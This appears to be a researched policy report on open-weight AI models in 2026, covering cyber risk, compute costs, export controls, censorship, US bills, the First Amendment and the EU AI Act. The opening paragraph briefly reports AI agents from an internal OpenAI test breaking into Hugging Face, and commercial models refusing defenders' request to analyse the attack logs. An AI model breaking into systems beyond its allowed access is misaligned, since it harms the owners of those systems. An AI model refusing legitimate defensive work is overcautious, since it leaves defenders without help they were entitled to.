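Defenders need these models too. In July 2026, AI agents from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the records inside the company. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested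 model of their own ready. However, nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. Developers could also offer vetted defenders emergency access to closed models.

Whether a release helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on who could have got a similar model anyway. With Commey's example values, a well-funded attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and an ordinary defender has 50%. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it raises the defender's expected ability more than the attacker's. But amateurs who couldn't otherwise get such a model gain the most, and some of them will misuse it.

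Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying these models takes a lot of computing power. Moonshot AI, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. But amateurs can rent the model from a host, and smaller models later reach similar scores.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions. Keeping the model closed did best in 38.2% of the quarter of cases with the most misuse by amateurs, compared with 2.5% of the quarter with the least. The best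 policy therefore depends heavily on how much amateurs misuse these models, and nobody can count misuse that happens on private machines.

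## Who holds power over AI when anyone can download a model

People who have downloaded a model can keep it whatever its developer or a government later decides. But running AI for a whole company or country also takes chips, electricity and skilled people, and a few companies and states own most of the chips. Open weights can therefore give more people control over a model without giving them the means to run it on that scale.

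### What a download provides

The table lists what an organisation needs to offer advanced AI to many users.

| Requirement | Does a download provide it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, permanently |
| Training runs | Only the result of a past one |
| Training data | No |
| Skilled people | No, though published methods help them learn |
| Chips | No |
| Electricity | No |
| Hosting | No, but users can choose among hosts |
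| A route to users | No |

Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 review of open AI, Tom's Hardware reports. None came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, told Krywko that organisations should be careful with models whose origins they cannot examine, because such a model might send their data back to its developer. A model cannot do this by itself, but an agent running on it could if it had internet access and the model had been trained to do so. Owners therefore also need control over the software around the model.

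IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that China cannot afford to run its models for the rest of the world in its own data centres, and that publishing the weights moves the cost of the machines to the countries that adopt the models.

### One copy and a hundred thousand agents

Everyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the same 1.56-terabyte file, but what they can do with it depends on their machines. AMD (2026) ran one copy on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each and 2,304 gigabytes in total. The weights leave about 740 gigabytes for the agents' caches and other working data.

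Each chip can read 8 terabytes a second, so the server needs at least 0.024 seconds to read all the weights once. When it serves many agents together, they use nearly all the experts, so each agent can write at most about 41 tokens a second. If the server runs 200 agents at half that speed, about 20 tokens a second each, every agent has up to 3.7 gigabytes for its cache. If each agent also reads ten new tokens for every one it writes, the arithmetic uses less than a quarter of the chips' rated speed.

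On these assumptions, 100,000 agents need 500 servers.

| | 200 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 1 | 500 |
| Chips | 8 | 4,000 |
| Power for the chips alone | 11 kilowatts | 5.6 megawatts |
| Rent at $3 per chip per hour | $210,000 a year | $105 million a year |

The number of agents per server could be very different in practice. If long inputs cut it to 50, the larger fleet would need 16,000 chips. Northflank, a company that helps customers deploy models, says Moonshot AI has not published a minimum number of chips. But Moonshot recommends at least 64, far more than AMD's eight.

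A university could afford the single server, but only large companies and governments could afford the fleet. With the same weights, the fleet's owner can search 500 times as much software for flaws in the same time. Owners of large fleets can also run more experiments, which helps them train the next model.

### The weeks without Fable 5

Customers can lose access to a closed model suddenly, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, when a US government order on foreign access led the company to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to the legal publication Lawfare, this was the first time the government had applied export controls to a model rather than to the chips that train it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, according to *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, a July report by the news agency AFP, published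 by eNCA.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. After two weeks, it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected federal agencies and companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 around the beginning of July.

Competitors reacted within days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and declared that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (Fortune, 2026). The company's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare describes all three announcements as responses to the order. But training a large model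 takes much longer than a day, so the order probably affected the timing and marketing of GLM-5.2 more than the decision to build it.

AFP also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The order cannot explain most of the drop, because it came only on 12 June. According to Fortune, the four most used models on OpenRouter that week were already Chinese, and AFP notes that the rising cost of closed models had been drawing people to open ones before the order.

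The order more clearly affected how businesses think about risk. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded the music company Stems Labs, told AFP that losing Fable was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs the company Barndoor AI, said no large company now buys from only one developer. These are only two founders' views, but IAPP cites a Politico report that the order had also unnerved executives whom the US Commerce Department was trying to interest in American AI. The executives warned that it might undercut the department's sales pitch abroad.

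### How open weights disperse power

Large American companies commonly depend on a few suppliers. Three providers handle about 88% of these companies' API use in finished products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote it, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open-weight one to owning. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which presents itself as America's open AI developer, but the June order supports the comparison.

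Companies that never download a model benefit too, because they can switch hosts and because open-weight models hold prices down. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much.

Governments and companies can adapt a downloaded model to a local language or their own documents without asking its developer. Sharma points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that Southeast Asia's main regional models build on both American and Chinese ones so that neither country can cut off the whole region.

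More than 230 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, made a broader case in a joint letter in July. The published text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. The comparison is limited because a programmer with a laptop can fix a flaw in open-source software and send the correction to everyone, whereas making a large model substantially better takes data and a great deal of computing. Few of the many people who can adapt Kimi K3 could build its successor.

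### Why control may stay with a few developers

A newcomer's main obstacles are collecting good training text, paying for failed experiments and finding people who can keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. The final training run is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 4 million hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $8 million, less than a tenth of the yearly rent for the 100,000 agents. France's Mistral has far more money than most newcomers could raise, but it still trails the best Chinese models. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Mistral Large 4 solved 59% of the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 78%.

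A shortage of chips limits even successful developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading founders of Chinese AI companies think the shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. The lag in benchmark scores is much shorter, but benchmarks measure how good a model is, not how many copies its owner can run. American export controls caused part of the shortage, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects such restrictions to help American companies for only a few years.

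Developers can also stop publishing new models. Sharma argues that countries depend on Chinese companies more for the next release than for the weights they already have. If no developer published another open-weight model after Kimi K3.1 Pro, everyone who had it could keep using it, but its lag behind closed models would grow from 93 days on 3 December 2026 to 458 days a year later.

China's government has begun to consider such limits. Its draft export controls of 16 October would cover some models that Chinese companies deploy abroad but exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would not apply to weights that are already public, and the commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. But if the government refused a licence for a strong new model, foreigners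 could still pay to use it on Chinese servers but could not keep a copy.

The same month, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a discussion of the draft by Vivek Chilukuri. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights and considers what this means for countries that want control over their own AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judges that Beijing is showing it can stop the release of open models but is not doing so now. Consistent with that view, Moonshot AI later published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than three weeks after the draft came out.

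Beijing has reasons both to keep Chinese models open and to restrict them. Cheung and Wang explain that open models help China make up for its lack of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. But CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that the closer Chinese models come to the frontier, the more each release spreads abilities that Beijing cannot control either.

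### How much the world relies on Chinese models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Their share of use depends heavily on which users are counted. Their share of traffic on OpenRouter, which handles only part of all AI use, rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in August 2025, according to a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in AFP's *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese*. The 30% was a peak, and the average over the year was about 13%. Large American companies, which buy nearly all their access from three providers, rely on Chinese models far less.

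Sharma compares the spread of Chinese models with that of Chinese telecom equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit for a national phone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Removing such equipment is also expensive. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural American networks, but the approved costs reached $4.98 billion.

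As Sharma acknowledges, this comparison fails for the weights themselves. A ministry can copy a Chinese model, keep it for good and, for now, switch to an American one within months. Sharma expects switching to become harder if engineers learn to work only with Chinese models and companies build their tools and fine-tuned versions around them.

Countries that run Chinese models could become more dependent on China if they also use Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese companies could run its 2026 model on the day it came out. When Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025, it planned to run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but it withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A country in that position needs the goodwill of both China and the United States, even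 though nobody can take away its copy of the weights.

### Political censorship in the weights

A downloaded Chinese model also reflects its developer's political training. Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. A reader who does not know the subject can easily notice a refusal but may miss a slanted answer.

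*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) warns that such controls spread with the models and could entrench Beijing's preferred narratives in other countries. A company that builds a history app on a Chinese model may pass on the controls without knowing it.

With open weights, other people can at least try to remove the censorship, which users of DeepSeek's own app cannot do. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about topics censored in China, using about 40,000 questions on some 300 topics. But this kind of training corrects only what the developers think to look for, and most people who use a model through a host get the original version.

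### The American answer

American companies have tried to offer an alternative since 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, and Reflection, which State of AI calls a Western answer to DeepSeek, raised $2 billion two months later. When Kimi K3 appeared, AFP still described Mistral as nearly the only Western company championing open models. By December, Thinking Machines, Meta and Amazon had published new ones.

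Amazon says customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). In Amazon's tests, Ergo beat every other American open-weight model on all seven coding benchmarks. The table compares Ergo with the strongest Chinese open-weight model and a closed American one.

| Test (% of tasks solved) | Questions | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
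|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's software tasks | Private | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | Private | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE | Public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

Ergo did better than Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of nine public ones. Moonshot AI may have tuned Kimi more closely to well-known benchmarks, which would fit the longer lag that open-weight models show on private tests. Or Amazon's private tests may resemble the work it trained Ergo to do. The first explanation would favor choosing Ergo and the second Kimi, and buyers can find out which model suits them only by testing both on their own tasks.

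Ergo also ties users to Amazon's chips to some extent. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised the model for those chips, and that it is unclear how easily other companies will be able to run it at first.

Sharma argues that American companies mostly sell the closed access that countries are trying to escape, and that the United States should offer good open models together with affordable computing and finance. Nvidia already makes such deals with governments to sell chips, but its customers then depend on Nvidia. In August, CNAS (2026) raised the concern that Chinese models are displacing those of American open-source developers at American firms.

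### Whether everyone should own the strongest models

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, reacted to Kimi K3 by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". He also acknowledged that Kimi K3 appeared to be a very good model. Ball's employer earns its money from closed models, but funding is a real problem for open-weight developers. Those that lose most of the spending on their models to other hosts, as DeepSeek does, may struggle to pay for the next generation.

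Companies that sell chips or rent out servers could pay to train models and release the weights for free. The owners of data centres would then hold more of the power. Power would still be concentrated, but differently from today, with Amazon and Nvidia in stronger positions than OpenAI.

Mozilla wants the opposite of what Ball wants. Its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, described the organisation's report on open AI as partly advocacy, so the report's figures deserve the same caution as OpenAI's warnings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks American companies would be wrong to give up on open weights, because people abroad will build on whatever they can get. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a healthy market needs both open and closed models, and that rules penalising open ones would favour the companies selling closed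 ones. Hedlin accepts that open-weight models carry particular risks but concludes that the United States should make building safer ones a national priority.

Anthropic is mainly worried that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain lasting military superiority or repress their own people. It considers the openness of models irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. On this view, the ability to train and run strong models matters more than who can download them. An open release still lets other countries study and use the model themselves, which they couldn't do if it were secret.

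R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only affects who can use it easily. The answer changes as open-weight models improve. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, users who switched to an open-weight model had to accept a weaker one. By November they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

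Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP in July that China would not want models as dangerous as Mythos to be open either. Moonshot AI weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, a milder step than keeping the model closed.

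## What governments can restrict, and what they have tried

Before a model is released, a government has to deal with only a few chipmakers and developers, but afterwards it may have to deal with anyone who has a copy. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points between the chip factory and the user.

### From the chip to the private machine

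| Point of control | What a state can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Restrict exports and track where chips go | Smuggling, rented chips abroad, Chinese chipmakers |
| Training run | Make developers report large runs or keep them within limits | Developers need less computing each year, and foreign runs are out of reach |
| Release | Require tests or approval | Binds only developers within the state's reach |
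| Download sites | Order a site to remove a model | Copies on foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud hosts | Make hosts check customers, or forbid them to offer a model | Foreign hosts, and models small enough to run without a host |
| Buyers | Forbid agencies and contractors to use a model | Criminals ignore purchasing rules |
| Private machine | Punish harmful use | Police rarely learn of it until someone is harmed |

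Chips are the easiest thing for governments to control because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. Anthropic argues that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Kimi K3 supports Chatham House's view, although Moonshot AI, its developer, has had trouble serving customers because it is short of chips.

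Some restricted chips also get past the controls. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify where their chips are, which would help against smuggling, but a Chinese developer could still rent chips that never leave their declared location.

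A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, so it is hard to hide. But developers who follow the leaders need much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5, and it scored almost as well. A limit on computing power low enough to cover such developers would also cover many harmless models.

A government can cover every copy of a model with one order only before the developer publishes it. China can give such an order to Moonshot, and the United States could pass a law allowing it to do the same with Amazon, but neither can easily give orders to the other's companies. American export rules are a poor tool for this because they generally do not cover published information. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models, but it exempted open ones, and the Trump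 administration dropped it that May. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would force developers to check who downloads them, which would end open access, and would still do little about misuse at home.

A government can order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down a model, but people may already have copied it. Copies of Meta's LLaMA spread within days of its 2023 leak. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, downloading all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours, and downloading a 16-gigabyte model for a gaming card takes about two minutes.

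A ban on downloads may not be legal in the United States either. Sharma gives this as the reason every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing. One likely obstacle is a 1988 law that stops presidents from using emergency economic powers to block imports of "informational materials". Judges relied partly on this law when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. It is still unclear whether the law covers model weights.

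Cloud hosts are a more practical point of control for the largest models. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so most of its users depend on a host, which has their payment details and can usually see their requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. Controlling hosts becomes less effective as the models that fit on a gaming card improve, because their users don't need a host.

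A government has full control over what it buys. The defence budget bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and other rules cover federal contracts and official devices. These measures address worries about spying and dependence. They do not reduce misuse, and extending them to private companies would not either because, as Anthropic points out, legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

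A state mostly has to rely on criminal law to restrict what people do with models on their own machines. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting computer crimes committed with AI, under existing laws. A state can also ban possession of a particular kind of model, as the British government proposed in 2025 for models designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Police could use such a law when they seize a computer, but it would not help them identify which computers to seize.

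### The American dispute of summer 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 led American officials to threaten Chinese developers. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said companies whose distillation amounts to theft could face sanctions and Entity List designations. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that Moonshot had already denied distilling Fable. Several researchers also doubted that the time between Fable 5's release and K3's completion was long enough for distillation on the alleged scale.

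Of the two threatened measures, sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with Moonshot, while the Entity List mainly restricts what people may export to a company. Someone who downloads a public file exports nothing to Moonshot, so SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) seems to go too far in describing a listing as effectively a ban on using the company's models without a licence. The Trump administration also reportedly considered an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would have affected users more directly than a listing.

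Businesses objected quickly. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the president on 22 July, warning that a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few large American providers. Fortune (2026) reported that two days later, Huang used his first post on X to share the industry letter in favour of open weights. The letter had 25 signatories at first, and OpenAI and Google joined within a day. By 3 August it had more than 270, including Amazon but not Anthropic, according to the list Microsoft published.

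The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, fund shared data and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They want narrow rules against unlawful distillation, since distillation is also a normal way to improve models. Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Meta and Mistral publish such models.

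Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He supports chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as a likely exception. Anthropic has a stake in this too, since it sells closed models and accuses Moonshot of copying them.

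Nvidia and Anthropic therefore both oppose a blanket ban but differ on what the government should require before a release. Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that the campaign went too far if it meant to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. The Trump administration had imposed none of the threatened measures by late July. The software industry was still worried in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

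### What the bills in Congress would mean for open weights

Officially, the American government relies on developers' cooperation. The June executive order lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a strong model before release, and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the government has gone further than this. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government asked it to, and officials approved the wider launch in July.

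Three bills would put some of this into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Developers follow their own safety plans, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
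| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

If these rules make no exception for open weights, Amazon or Meta would have to meet them before publishing a model. A mistaken approval would be worse for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders, which could shut down a closed service within hours. An order against an open-weight model could stop American hosts from offering it but could not affect copies on private machines.

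Some duties would lose their purpose once a developer publishes its model's weights. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic risks, protecting their weights from theft and responding to incidents (summary, Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A developer has no reason to guard a file it has given away, and it cannot respond to an incident by changing other people's copies. But the duty to assess risks before release still makes sense. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage (bill text, Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

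The FRONTIER Act might not cover small developers, because it applies only above thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider that act's biggest problem. At their recent pace, open-weight developers would catch up with today's best closed models well before those measures started.

### Whether weights count as speech

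An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

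A Lawfare essay argues, by contrast, that language models are models of human expression and therefore have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. Possibly nobody at the company shares a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle, so that opinion is hard to treat as a message from one person to another. But some laws on models could still violate the First Amendment.

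Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights, since a person can't learn an opinion by reading a trillion numbers. Even if courts treated weights as speech, some restrictions could survive. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted what the program did. By the same reasoning, a rule about a model's ability to write cyberattacks would be easier to defend than one about the political views in its output.

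Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In a 1965 case, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law does not protect it. Similar protections would prevent an AI regulator from blocking a model simply by never finishing its review.

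### The European Union's partial exemption

Many rules on AI do not yet treat open-weight and closed models differently, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The EU's AI Act is an exception. It gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties:

1. keep technical documentation
2. give information to companies that build on the model
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law
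4. publish a summary of the training data

Developers of open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because its licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, and under the European Commission's guidelines such conditions rule out the exemption.

The exemption also excludes models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

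Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Amazon's Ergo would pass it after about 30 trillion. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same scores, though Kimi K2.5 stayed below the threshold and GPT-5 was well above it, so the amount of training computation is a poor measure of ability. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

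These duties can bind a developer that no longer controls the copies of its model because they apply to the company, which can test the model and write the required documents before publishing it. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, or restrict the model on the European market. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, although developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A fine is a serious threat only to a company that earns money in Europe.

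Duties that continue after release are harder to carry out, because a developer cannot report an incident it never hears about, such as one on a private machine. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps of this kind in the EU's rules. Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties, but the EU's guidelines generally require the modification to use more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation, so a person who makes a model dangerous this way will usually avoid these duties, though criminal law still applies.

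### What Beijing has signalled

On 17 July 2026, at an AI conference in Shanghai, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks some observers read too much into this line when they concluded that China had committed itself to open weights. Xi also called for keeping AI secure and controllable and for better measures against losing control of it. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

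The releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that officials did not consider them too risky. Open models also win China goodwill and may bring business to its cloud companies. But the October draft of export controls suggests that officials may want to restrict open models.

Webster doubts the common expectation that Beijing will restrict open models because dissidents could use them. The strongest models can need hardware costing millions of dollars, developers train political limits into the weights, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass identity checks and surveillance. Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to act if open models threaten China's own computer networks. Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models at hacking, but if a later Chinese model catches up, Beijing will have a stronger reason to intervene.

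### Five alternatives to a ban

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could ban open-weight models in practice. For models already public, the answer is mostly no. The main alternatives therefore concern future releases or the harm people do with existing models.

**Testing before release** is the restriction that burdens developers of safe models least, but how well it works depends on the testers' resources. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that would require the government to test each frontier model but not let it block a release. Developers could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Congress could fix this by paying for more staff and giving testers the power to block a release. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week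 of its launch, so tests can be done quickly, though they examined only hacking. Removing the deadline would be riskier, because a slow regulator could then block lawful releases and would be more likely to lose in court. Tests of open-weight models also have to include versions with refusals removed, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

**Delaying a release** achieves little if people can get a similar model elsewhere. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues this about the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards. The objection is strong when a model trails its competitors, but much less so when it has an ability that no downloadable model has. A sensible rule would delay only models with such an ability, and give defenders access in the meantime.

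**Liability** would make developers pay for harm their models cause, giving them a reason to be careful even where no regulator is watching. But victims can rarely tell which model a criminal used, and a developer may have had no part in a later modification. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* suggests dividing responsibility among the developer, the site that distributes the model and the company that builds a product with it, according to what each controls. That would work for a faulty medical app, where the victim knows whom to sue, but would do little about an anonymous attacker with a private copy.

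**Licensing** goes furthest, because a developer would need permission to publish. Supporters point to the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, mocked Amodei's position as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A more serious concern is that strict American licensing could push users towards Chinese models. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the same tests to every model that American hosts offer, including foreign ones, but that would not cover private downloads. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats aircraft certification as a useful template, but a regulator cannot withdraw a downloaded model the way it can ground a faulty aircraft. The licence would therefore have to be stricter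 for open weights, or come in stages. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a staged system, in which developers may release a model more openly as they show that it is safe.

Governments can **prepare society** for abilities that will spread anyway without controlling the weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that institutions have to adapt to widely available powerful tools, even if governments also regulate the most capable models. Amodei's example of biology is the best argument against relying on preparation alone. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan calls for technical safeguards and common release standards alongside preparation. But even a country that tests every model released at home still needs vaccines and patched computers, because it cannot test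 a model that a foreign developer keeps secret until releasing the weights.
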